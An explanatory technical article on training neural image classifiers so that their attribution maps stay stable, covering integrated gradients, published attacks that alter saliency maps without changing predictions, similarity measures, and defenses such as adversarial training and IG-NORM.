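# Training neural networks to give stable attribution maps

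## Attribution maps and the attacks that change them

A neural network that classifies a photograph returns a score for each possible label but does not show which parts of the photograph produced those scores. Given a trained network and one input, an attribution method assigns each feature of the input (a pixel in an image, a word in a text) a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. Together, these numbers form the attribution map. An attribution map drawn over an image looks like a heat map and is called a saliency map. Developers use attribution maps to find faults in their models, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

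Attribution maps can change greatly when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice, even if the predicted class stays the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a network that classifies two visually identical pathology images as malignant but produces maps that highlight different regions. This is a serious problem for a clinician who uses the map to choose a biopsy site, even though both predictions are right. Attributional robustness is the degree to which a map stays the same under such small changes. Since 2019, several research groups have tried to increase it by changing how they train the network.

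### The input gradient and integrated gradients

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that a network computes for class $c$ on input $x$, before it converts its scores into probabilities. The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, $\nabla_x S_c(x)$. Its entry for feature $i$ is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and all the others stay put. Some methods differentiate the loss, the penalty that training minimizes, instead of the class score. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values and divide by their sum,

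$$I(x)_i = \frac{|\partial S_c(x)/\partial x_i|}{\sum_j |\partial S_c(x)/\partial x_j|},$$

so that scaling the whole map up or down does not count as a change.

The input gradient can be zero for a feature that the output depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where the activation function ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at $x=1$ and staying there. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore 0, and the map assigns zero attribution to the network's only feature.

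Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), compares the input $x$ with a second input $x'$, the baseline, which stands for the absence of any signal. For images the usual baseline is a black picture. With $F$ for the network's output, the attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In words: go in a straight line from the baseline to the input, average the input gradient along the way, and multiply by the distance that the feature travelled. In the toy network the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1. That equals the full change in the output, which is no accident. IG satisfies completeness,

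$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x'),$$

which means that the attributions add up to the change in output between the two ends of the path. If the output at the baseline is close to zero, as it usually is for a black image, the map splits the score itself among the pixels. Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient evaluations at 20 to 300. An IG map thus costs that many times more than an input gradient.

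Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, use the fact that IG can be defined between any two inputs, along any smooth curve that joins them. The second input can therefore be a slightly perturbed copy of the first instead of a black image. IG then divides the change between the two copies among the pixels, and completeness still holds. The inventors of IG argued that it was the only method of its kind to meet a short list of reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and they offer repaired versions with different lists of axioms. The repaired lists still include completeness, the property that matters most for training, but the original argument for treating IG as the one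 canonical map no longer holds.

### The attack as an optimization problem

An attribution attack is a search for a perturbation $\delta$ that changes the map as much as possible within set limits. Ghorbani and colleagues write it as

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\;\text{and}\;\; \mathrm{class}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{class}(x).$$

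$D$ is some measure of how far apart two maps are. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$. A common budget for colour images is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. Budgets vary widely between datasets. For MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues allow 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

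An attack on an attribution map must leave the predicted class unchanged, so someone who monitors only the labels won't notice it. This differs from the older problem of adversarial examples, where the attacker perturbs an image to make the network misclassify it.

### Measuring how far two maps differ

Four measures are common in this literature. One is top-k intersection, the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that remain in the top $k$ after the perturbation. It ignores the order within the top $k$ and everything below it. Researchers choose $k$ based on image size, commonly 100 for small images and 1,000 for larger ones.

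Kendall's tau compares two maps' complete rankings of the features. A pair of features is concordant if both maps put them in the same order and discordant if the maps put them in opposite orders. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and is around 0 for unrelated rankings.

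Spearman's rank correlation has the same range but is computed from how far each feature moves in the ranking. For $n$ features without ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the change in rank of feature $i$.

Cosine similarity treats the two maps as vectors and divides their dot product by the product of their lengths, so it depends on the size of the scores rather than their ranks. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) uses cosine distance, which is one minus cosine similarity.

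If a map ranks four features A, B, C, D and the perturbation changes the order to B, A, C, D, only one of the six pairs, A–B, has switched order. Five pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The top two features are still A and B, so top-2 intersection is 100%, but the top feature has changed from A to B, so top-1 intersection is 0%. Spearman's correlation is 0.8, since A and B have each moved by one place. Cosine similarity depends on the actual scores. If A, B, C and D had scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the attack swapped those of A and B, it would be 0.97. The same swap can therefore give results from 0% to 100%, depending on the measure and the choice of $k$, so a percentage means very little unless the measure is also reported.

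Ghorbani and colleagues reported Spearman's correlation and top-k intersection. Chen and colleagues replaced Spearman's correlation with Kendall's tau after finding that, on two of their datasets, Spearman's often stayed high for pairs of maps that looked different. Later work mostly followed Chen and colleagues.

### The Iterative Feature Importance Attack

The standard way to solve the optimization problem is the Iterative Feature Importance Attack (IFIA), which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced. IFIA needs a version of $D$ with a useful gradient. Top-k intersection has no useful gradient because it is a count, so the attack uses the scores themselves. The most common form of IFIA, the top-k attack, proceeds as follows.

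1. Compute the map of the original image and note the set $B$ of its $k$ highest-scored features.
2. Define $D$ as minus the sum of the scores that the features in $B$ receive on the perturbed image. $D$ rises as those features lose importance.
3. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the image, keep only its sign, and move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Clip any pixel that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value.
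5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of iterations. Among all the images produced on the way, return the one with the largest $D$ that still has the original predicted class.

The attack applies the class constraint only in the final selection. Two variants use a different $D$. The mass-center attack maximizes the distance between the centres of gravity of the two maps, and a region-targeted variant maximizes the total score inside a chosen part of the image. With the region-targeted variant, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the highlighted area of a correctly classified trailer truck to a cloud above it. Step 3 differentiates a gradient, and in a ReLU network that second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the attack computes it on a copy of the network that uses softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU. The resulting images also change the original network's attribution maps.

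Ghorbani and colleagues ran their attacks for 300 iterations on each of 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using a small pre-trained network called SqueezeNet. For comparison, they also shifted every pixel at random by plus or minus 8. With that noise alone, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three attribution methods tested. The top-k and mass-center attacks both did far more damage than the noise, and IG was the hardest method to attack. The noise result is in some ways more worrying, because it means a good part of the instability occurs without an attacker.

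Chen and colleagues ran the top-k attack with a budget of 8 against IG maps on Flower, a dataset of 17 kinds of flower, using a network they had trained in the ordinary way. The network classified 86.76% of the clean test images correctly. After the attack, the top-1000 intersection was 8.12%. The images measure 128 by 128 pixels, so if each pixel has one score, two unrelated rankings would share about 6% of their top 1,000 by chance. The attack had therefore removed nearly all agreement about which pixels mattered most. Kendall's tau for the same maps was still 0.50, since much of the order among the remaining pixels survived. The test set held only 136 images, which is few for figures reported to two decimal places, but the effect is large enough that the conclusion does not depend on that precision.

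### The targeted attack

IFIA in its top-k form wrecks a map without regard to what replaces it. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also dictate the replacement. They pick a target map $h^t$, for instance the map of a different photograph, and look for a perturbed image $x_{adv}$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2,$$

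where $h$ is the attribution map and $g$ the full vector of network outputs. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second holds the outputs in place, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. The search is plain gradient descent on the pixels. After each iteration the attack clamps the pixel values to the valid range, so that the result remains an image. Here too softplus stands in for ReLU, with a parameter $\beta$ that for most methods rises from 10 to 100 during the search, which brings the smooth network ever closer to the real one. Dombrowski and colleagues then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network.

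Dombrowski and colleagues' formulation differs from IFIA in two ways that matter for interpreting later results. It keeps all the class probabilities nearly constant, which is stricter than keeping only the top class. But its loss contains no fixed budget $\epsilon$, so they instead checked afterwards that the perturbed images closely resembled the originals.

They attacked 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods, including the input gradient and IG, on VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the time. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001. The manipulated maps were close to their targets by every similarity measure they used. In the main example, the manipulated map of a photograph reads "this explanation was manipulated". The attack gave comparable results on three other architectures and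 also worked on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

Researchers who test a defence now often use both attacks, as Singh and colleagues did. Attacks have also extended beyond the image classifiers of 2017 to 2019. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes an attack on the explanations of vision-language models, which process images and text together. The attacker has only partial access to the model, and the perturbations carry over between architectures and explanation methods.

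### Why the remedy lies in the network

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network, rather than the attribution method, causes the maps to differ. An input gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed image, and that sensitivity differs even though the two images are almost identical.

To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the input gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A linear model has $H = 0$, so perturbing the input cannot change its gradient map. For the simplest nonlinear model, $S = g(w^\top x)$, Ghorbani and colleagues show that the relative change in the map under the worst perturbation is proportional to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the perturbation budget times the sum of the absolute weights. If the Euclidean norm of $w$ is fixed, that sum can grow with the number of pixels, so large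 images should be easier to attack than small ones. Consistent with this, their experiments found CIFAR-10 images more resistant than ImageNet images, but they used a different network for each dataset, so the difference may not be due to image size alone.

In this simple model, the perturbation that changes the map most also changes the prediction most. This isn't always true of deep networks. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be orthogonal. An attack can therefore change the map substantially while barely changing the score, and a network hardened against misclassification may still have unstable maps.

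Dombrowski and colleagues explain the same idea geometrically. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface of inputs on which the network's output is constant, so if a small step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved. For a softplus network, they prove that the change in the normalized gradient between two points on the surface is at most $\beta C$ times the distance between them along the surface, where $C$ depends on the weights. ReLU corresponds to an infinite $\beta$. Its surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and the bound no longer limits how much the gradient can change.

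*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, restates these findings as a general result and adds that the change in the map can be made arbitrarily large, which neither team showed. A given ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, and therefore finitely many gradients, so the change is bounded, though the bound may be large.

Dombrowski and colleagues used their bound to smooth the explanation by computing maps with a small $\beta$. They didn't change the model, and left modifying the training process for future work. Changing the training is the more direct remedy if the fault lies in the network, but no loss function for stability can ensure that the maps are correct. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a very stable map can still highlight a misleading region. Chen and colleagues had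 conceded in 2019 that robust attributions are not necessarily correct, but maintained that a model with brittle attributions can never be trusted.

### PGD adversarial training, the usual baseline

Nearly every method for stable maps borrows its structure from a defence of predictions, which also serves as the baseline in the comparisons. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, train a network with weights $\theta$ to solve

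$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and $y$ the correct label. Each round of training has an inner step and an outer step. The inner step searches for a damaging perturbation by projected gradient descent (PGD): start at a random point within the budget, move every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, bring back any pixel that has left the permitted range, and repeat. The outer step then updates the weights on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary training example. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 and seven inner iterations of size 2, the resulting network had a natural accuracy (on clean images) of 87.3% and an adversarial accuracy (on images perturbed to cause misclassification) of 45.8% against a stronger attack of 20 iterations. The same architecture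 reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so the protection cost about eight percentage points. These are figures from 2017, and their use here is to show the size of the trade.

Adversarial training changes attribution maps even though its objective has no term for them. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms earlier observations that adversarially trained networks have sparser maps, with importance concentrated on fewer pixels. It also finds that the maps are more stable under random Gaussian noise, though sometimes still brittle. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for the sparsity. In the regime it analyses, adversarial training is equivalent to choosing a classifier that balances accuracy and complexity against the average sum of the absolute values of its input gradient's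 entries, and penalties on such sums are known to push small entries to zero. If a new attribution loss includes adversarial training and is shown to beat only an ordinarily trained network, its whole advantage may therefore come from the adversarial training.

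## How one training step works

Most methods for stable attribution maps keep the inner and outer steps of PGD adversarial training, but their inner step searches for the perturbation that changes the map most. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, state the general form and derive several earlier methods from it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(I_\theta(x),\, I_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

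Here $I_\theta(x)$ is the attribution map of image $x$ under the weights $\theta$, $x'$ is a copy of $x$ perturbed within the budget $\epsilon$, and $D$ measures how far apart the maps of $x$ and $x'$ are. Without the classification loss $L$, training could produce a useless network that returns the same scores for every image. Such a network has an input gradient of zero everywhere, so no perturbation can change its map.

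The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training may give up for stability. When Singh and colleagues raised it on CIFAR-10, the maps became more stable until $\lambda$ reached about 0.75 and then stopped improving, while accuracy on clean images began to fall. Chen and colleagues found that training failed to converge if the weight on their attribution term was too large. Values of $\lambda$ from different methods aren't comparable, because each method's $D$ has its own scale.

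An attribution attack must keep the predicted class the same, but the training objective omits this condition. Training therefore includes some perturbations that change the class and so are not attribution attacks. One of Ivankay and colleagues' two search procedures restores the condition by stopping as soon as the class changes.

### The inner step and the outer step

For one batch of images with labels, a training step looks like this:

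```
# Inner step: weights fixed, search for x'
x' = x + random noise between -ε and ε
repeat a times:
    g  = gradient of D(I(x), I(x')) with respect to x'
    x' = x' + α · sign(g)
    move x' back to within ε of x, and into the valid pixel range

# Outer step: x' fixed, update the weights
loss = L(x, y) + λ · D(I(x), I(x'))
θ    = θ - (learning rate) · gradient of loss with respect to θ
```

The random start is necessary for many choices of $D$. At $x'=x$ the two maps are identical, so $D$ is at its minimum. If $D$ is smooth, its gradient there is zero, so a search that started at $x$ would never move.

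The outer step treats $x'$ as a constant, although a change in the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. This is justified by Danskin's theorem, a standard result about min-max problems, which says that under mild conditions the gradient of the maximum with respect to the weights equals the gradient at the maximizing $x'$. The theorem assumes that the search has found the true maximum, which a few steps of gradient ascent on a deep network can't guarantee.

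Chen and colleagues ran 40 inner iterations on MNIST and 7 on colour images. Singh and colleagues ran 3.

### Where the methods differ

Methods with this structure differ in which attribution method they stabilize. Singh and colleagues train on the input gradient, while Chen and colleagues and Ivankay and colleagues train on IG. Since IG averages many gradients, Chen and colleagues save time by approximating it with 5 or 10 points on the path in the inner step and 50 in the outer step.

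The dissimilarity $D$ also varies between methods. Researchers report top-k intersection and Kendall's tau after training, but neither has a useful gradient, so every method trains on a smooth substitute. Ivankay and colleagues use the correlation between the scores in the two maps. Singh and colleagues depart further from the general form by comparing the map at $x'$ with the image itself instead of the map at $x$.

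A method can evaluate the classification loss on the clean image, as in the objective above, or on the perturbed one. The second option often places both terms inside the search:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\big\{L(\theta,x',y) + \lambda\, D\big(I_\theta(x), I_\theta(x')\big)\big\}\Big].$$

The search now looks for a perturbation that damages both the prediction and the map. With $\lambda=0$ this is exactly PGD adversarial training, so such a method trains for robust predictions as well as stable maps. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) also presents its method as an extension of the robust-prediction objective. Chen et al. and Ivankay et al. each tested one loss with the clean image and one with the perturbed image. Singh et al. chose an intermediate arrangement, in which the search maximizes only the attribution loss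 and the outer step then evaluates both losses at the resulting $x'$.

### Differentiating a gradient

If the attribution map is already a gradient, both steps have to differentiate it again. Let $I(x') = \nabla_{x'} S_c(x')$, and let $v$ be the gradient of $D$ with respect to the entries of that map. By the chain rule, the inner step needs

$$\nabla_{x'} D = \frac{\partial^2 S_c}{\partial x'\,\partial x'}\,v,$$

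and the outer step needs the product of $v$ with the mixed second derivatives $\partial^2 S_c/\partial\theta\,\partial x'$, plus a similar term for the clean map. Software computes these products by differentiating through the calculation of the first gradient. It never has to build the full matrix, which for a 32-by-32 colour image would have more than nine million entries in the inner step alone. The extra passes through the network still make training slower, by a factor of about four in one recent comparison.

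The inner step needs second derivatives, but those of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere. Take a network with one input and one hidden unit, $S(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$. Its input gradient is $aw$ when $wx+b$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The gradient is constant on each side of the kink at $wx+b=0$, so the second derivative is zero on both sides. Larger ReLU networks are linear within each of many small regions, so their second derivatives are zero inside those regions too. The inner step therefore gets a gradient of zero even when a much steeper region lies just within the budget.

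This problem affects the outer step less. In the same example, the derivative of $aw$ with respect to $w$ is $a$, so training can still change the slope. But $b$, which helps set the position of the kink, has a derivative of zero. If $x$ and $x'$ lie on opposite sides of the kink, moving it would make their maps agree, but ReLU provides no gradient for doing so.

IG gives the inner step a nonzero gradient because it multiplies the averaged input gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, but that gradient can be wrong. With a baseline of 0, the toy network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has an IG attribution of 1 for every input above 1, so the attribution's true derivative at $x=2$ is zero. Software that replaces the integral with a sum and then differentiates the sum returns 0.5, the average slope along the path. The error arises because this calculation treats the slope at each point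 as constant, although the kink moves along the path as the input changes.

### The softplus replacement

The usual remedy, as in the attacks, is to replace ReLU with softplus when computing the attribution loss. Softplus and its second derivative are

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{\log(1+e^{\beta z})}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{softplus}_\beta''(z) = \beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big),$$

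where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. At $z=0$ the sigmoid $\sigma$ is 0.5, so with $\beta=50$ the second derivative is $50 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5$. At $z=0.2$ it has fallen to about 0.002.

| Input to the unit, $z$ | ReLU | Softplus, $\beta=50$ | Softplus, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

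The area under the second derivative of softplus is 1 for every $\beta$, because the slope always rises from 0 to 1. A large $\beta$ concentrates that area in a narrow spike, so only units with inputs close to zero contribute. A small $\beta$ spreads it over a wider range of inputs, so more units contribute, but the network differs more from the ReLU network. The largest gap between softplus and ReLU is $(\log 2)/\beta$, which is 0.014 for $\beta=50$ and 0.69 for $\beta=1$.

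Singh and colleagues use softplus with $\beta=50$ for the attribution loss and ordinary ReLU for the classification loss, with the same weights in both. On CIFAR-10, their maps became more stable and then less stable as $\beta$ increased, which fits this trade-off. The drawback is that training stabilizes the softplus network's maps, but the user sees the ReLU network's maps.

Ivankay and colleagues avoid that mismatch by computing the map with ReLU and substituting softplus, with $\beta=1$, only where the search needs a second derivative. The search then works on the real map, though it follows only an estimate of how the map will change.

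### Attributing the log-probability

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, leave the activation function alone and change the quantity they attribute. Instead of the class score $S_c$, they differentiate the negative log-probability of the class,

$$-\log p_c = \log\sum_k e^{S_k} - S_c, \qquad \nabla_x(-\log p_c) = \sum_k p_k\nabla_x S_k - \nabla_x S_c.$$

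Within one linear region of a ReLU network the gradients $\nabla_x S_k$ are constant, but the probabilities $p_k$ change with the input, so the map changes too. Its derivative is

$$J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J,$$

where the rows of $J$ are the input gradients of the class scores. This is generally nonzero even though every score has a second derivative of zero.

Mehrpanah and colleagues use this map in their theory and in their test attacks, which lets them attack a ReLU network without first modifying it. Their training method has no inner step, so they don't use the map in a min-max training loop. However, Chen and colleagues had already used a similar map in training. Their IG map attributes the loss rather than the class score, and the usual cross-entropy loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class.

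The new second derivatives may not help a search much. With two classes, the matrix above equals $p(1-p)\,gg^\top$, where $g$ is the difference between the two score gradients. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident, so the signal is weakest for the confident predictions that a well-trained network mostly makes. Within a linear region, the two-class map is a fixed vector multiplied by $1-p$, so a perturbation changes only its length. Any $D$ that ignores length, such as cosine distance, would again have a gradient of zero. With ten classes, as in Mehrpanah and colleagues' main experiments, the direction can change as probability shifts among the other nine. But the formula still has no information about nearby kinks, where the score gradients themselves change. Softplus supplies that information, at least for kinks close enough to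 the input.

These difficulties matter less for networks that don't use ReLU. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that vision transformers, a common type of image network, normally use GELU, an activation function that is already smooth.

### When the search is weak

A poor search returns an $x'$ whose map differs from the original by less than the budget allows. The outer step then lowers $D$ at that point but may leave the worst perturbation in the budget as damaging as before. In the extreme case, the inner gradient is exactly zero, so $x'$ never leaves its random starting point and the method trains the network against random noise. Too few iterations, a coarse approximation of IG or an unsuitable $\beta$ can each cause a milder version of this failure.

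The same weakness can go undetected in testing, because attribution attacks rely on the same second derivatives. Ivankay and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained MNIST network with different values of $\beta$ and found that the top-k intersection changed considerably. At extreme values, the second derivatives vanished and the attack could no longer find good perturbations, so an undefended network would appear stable. They showed this failure only for the test attack, but the inner step of their training uses the same approximation and would fail for the same reason.

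A short search may be enough. Singh and colleagues varied the number of inner iterations on CIFAR-10 and found that stability, clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy all levelled off after three. Three iterations may find nearly the worst perturbation, or the search may stall there so that further iterations add nothing. To check that the network wasn't resisting attacks merely because its gradients were unhelpful to an attacker, they ran longer attacks and one that uses no gradients. Adversarial accuracy was 37.58% after 40 iterations and 37.18% after 500, and the gradient-free attack was no more effective. Those attacks targeted the predictions, so they don't show whether a better search would have changed the maps.

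The outer step can also fall short even when the inner step works well. When Chen and colleagues stopped training on MNIST, the classification loss was typically around 1 while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20, so the perturbations the search found were still changing the attributions substantially. They suspected that second derivatives are numerically unstable in deep networks, and saw training become more erratic as they added layers. They also considered that the architecture might be unsuitable.

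Testing with an attack much stronger than the inner search is the best way to avoid mistaking a weak search for a stable network. On Flower, Chen and colleagues trained with 7 iterations but tested with 100, and kept the most damaging of three runs for each image. Ivankay and colleagues used 7 iterations for both training and testing, so a longer search might have found worse perturbations.

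## Penalizing integrated gradients between an input and its perturbed copy

The general objective compares two attribution maps, one for the clean image and one for its perturbed copy. Robust Attribution Regularization, which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, needs only one map. Its IG path starts at the clean image $x$ and ends at the perturbed copy $x'$, and the map attributes the classification loss $L$ instead of a class score:

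$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = (x'_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L(\theta,\,x+\alpha(x'-x),\,y)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

By completeness, the entries sum to $L(\theta,x',y)-L(\theta,x,y)$, the change in loss caused by the perturbation. If the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the entries sum to 0.3. One pixel might account for all of it, or some pixels might total 2.3 while others total −2.0. In the second case, the perturbation has large effects that mostly cancel.

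To keep such effects small, Chen and colleagues add the size of this map to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big)\Big].$$

The size function $s$ turns the map into a single number. The full formulation also allows curved paths and attributions to the units of a hidden layer, but the experiments use straight paths and attributions to pixels.

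Ivankay and colleagues showed how this penalty fits the general objective. If the clean image $x$ is the baseline for both maps, its map is zero everywhere because the baseline and the input are the same. The difference between the two maps is then the map from $x$ to the perturbed copy $x'$.

### The two losses

Chen and colleagues train with two versions. The first, IG-NORM, measures size by the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries:

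$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{x'} \|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1\Big].$$

IG-SUM-NORM uses the plain sum of the entries plus $\beta$ times their 1-norm, and sets $\lambda=1$. The plain sum is the change in the loss, so adding it to $L(\theta,x,y)$ gives $L(\theta,x',y)$, and the objective simplifies to

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y) + \beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1\big\}\Big].$$

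IG-SUM-NORM is therefore PGD adversarial training with an attribution penalty on top. IG-NORM evaluates the classification loss on the clean image only.

### Older training methods as special cases

Setting $\beta=0$ in IG-SUM-NORM gives exactly the objective of PGD adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore already penalizes the plain sum of an IG map's entries.

A different simplification leads to input-gradient regularization, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1992. If the sum that approximates the IG integral keeps only its first point, the clean image itself, then

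$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') \approx (x'_i-x_i)\,\frac{\partial L(\theta,x,y)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each pixel can move by at most $\epsilon$, so the largest possible 1-norm is $\epsilon\sum_i|\partial L/\partial x_i|$, reached when every pixel moves to the edge of the budget. This formula replaces the inner search, so the objective becomes the classification loss plus a penalty on the input gradient at the clean image. With a budget in the Euclidean norm and the squared 1-norm as the size function, the same argument gives a penalty on the squared Euclidean norm of the gradient. The approximation takes little compute, but it misses steep regions that are near the image but don't include it.

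The plain sum has a different weakness, which is that positive and negative attributions can cancel. For example, when the input to $L = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ moves from $(0,0)$ to $(0.1,0.1)$, the slope in $x_1$ rises from 0 to 0.2 and averages 0.1, so the attribution to $x_1$ is $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. By the same calculation, the attribution to $x_2$ is −0.01. The sum is 0, because the loss is 0 at both ends, while the 1-norm is 0.02. A method that uses only the sum therefore doesn't penalize this perturbation. The inner search also finds different perturbations under the two measures. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the loss rises most, by 0.01, when only $x_1$ moves, but the 1-norm is largest when both inputs move as far as they can.

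The 1-norm of a map is never smaller than its sum. With $\lambda=1$, the IG-NORM objective is therefore at least as large as the worst-case loss that PGD adversarial training minimizes, so a low IG-NORM objective would guarantee a low worst-case loss. Chen and colleagues prove this kind of bound for a simpler penalty, the largest absolute change in the loss within the budget. The guarantee holds only if the inner search finds the true maximum, which it may not.

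### When the sum and the 1-norm agree

For a one-layer network, the sum and the 1-norm lead to the same training objective. Suppose the label $y$ is −1 or 1 and the loss is $g(-y\,w^\top x)$, where $w$ holds the weights and $g$ is differentiable, convex and never decreasing. Logistic regression, with $g(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, is an example. Chen and colleagues prove that IG-NORM with $\lambda=1$ and PGD adversarial training both reduce to minimizing the average of

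$$g\big(-y\,w^\top x + \epsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

This is a form of soft-margin training, in which an example must lie well clear of the decision boundary to get a low loss.

The proof starts from the IG map, which has a closed form here. Write $z=-y\,w^\top x$ for the argument of $g$ at the clean input, $\Delta=x'-x$ for the perturbation, and $d=-y\,w^\top\Delta$ for the resulting change in that argument. Then

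$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1 = \frac{g(z+d)-g(z)}{d}\;\sum_i |w_i\Delta_i|.$$

The fraction is the slope of a straight line between two points on the graph of $g$. Since $g$ is convex, that slope never falls as $d$ increases, so the fraction is largest when $d$ is largest. The sum on the right is largest when every feature moves by the full $\epsilon$. Choosing $\Delta_i=-y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,\epsilon$ maximizes both $d$ and the sum, and each equals $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Every feature then raises the loss, so the attributions don't cancel and their 1-norm equals their sum.

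For instance, in logistic regression with $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(1,1)$, $y=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the worst perturbation is $(-0.1, 0.1)$. It raises the loss by 0.090, from 0.313 to 0.403, and the map attributes 0.060 of that increase to the first feature and 0.030 to the second.

Chen and colleagues conclude that robust interpretation and robust prediction coincide for such models. The training objectives do coincide, but we can learn little from this about the stability of gradient maps. The input gradient of this loss is always a multiple of $w$, so a perturbation cannot change how the gradient map ranks features by absolute score, however the model was trained. The theorem is more useful for identifying where the two objectives differ, which they can do only when a network has more layers and its slopes can change sign from one input to the next.

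A distributional version of the method perturbs the whole data distribution and limits the average size of the perturbation, so some images may change more than others. Chen and colleagues prove that this version leads to a per-image problem that penalizes larger perturbations more heavily instead of setting a fixed limit. They considered this problem close enough to their first objective that they trained only with the first. A NeurIPS reviewer called the distributional part gratuitous for that reason.

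### What the penalty leaves out

IG-NORM penalizes steepness in the loss, but gradient maps are unstable because of the loss's curvature. The penalty therefore differs from the change in the map that a user sees. For example, if the loss were linear in the pixels with weights $w$, no attack could change its gradient map, but the penalty would still be $\epsilon\|w\|_1$.

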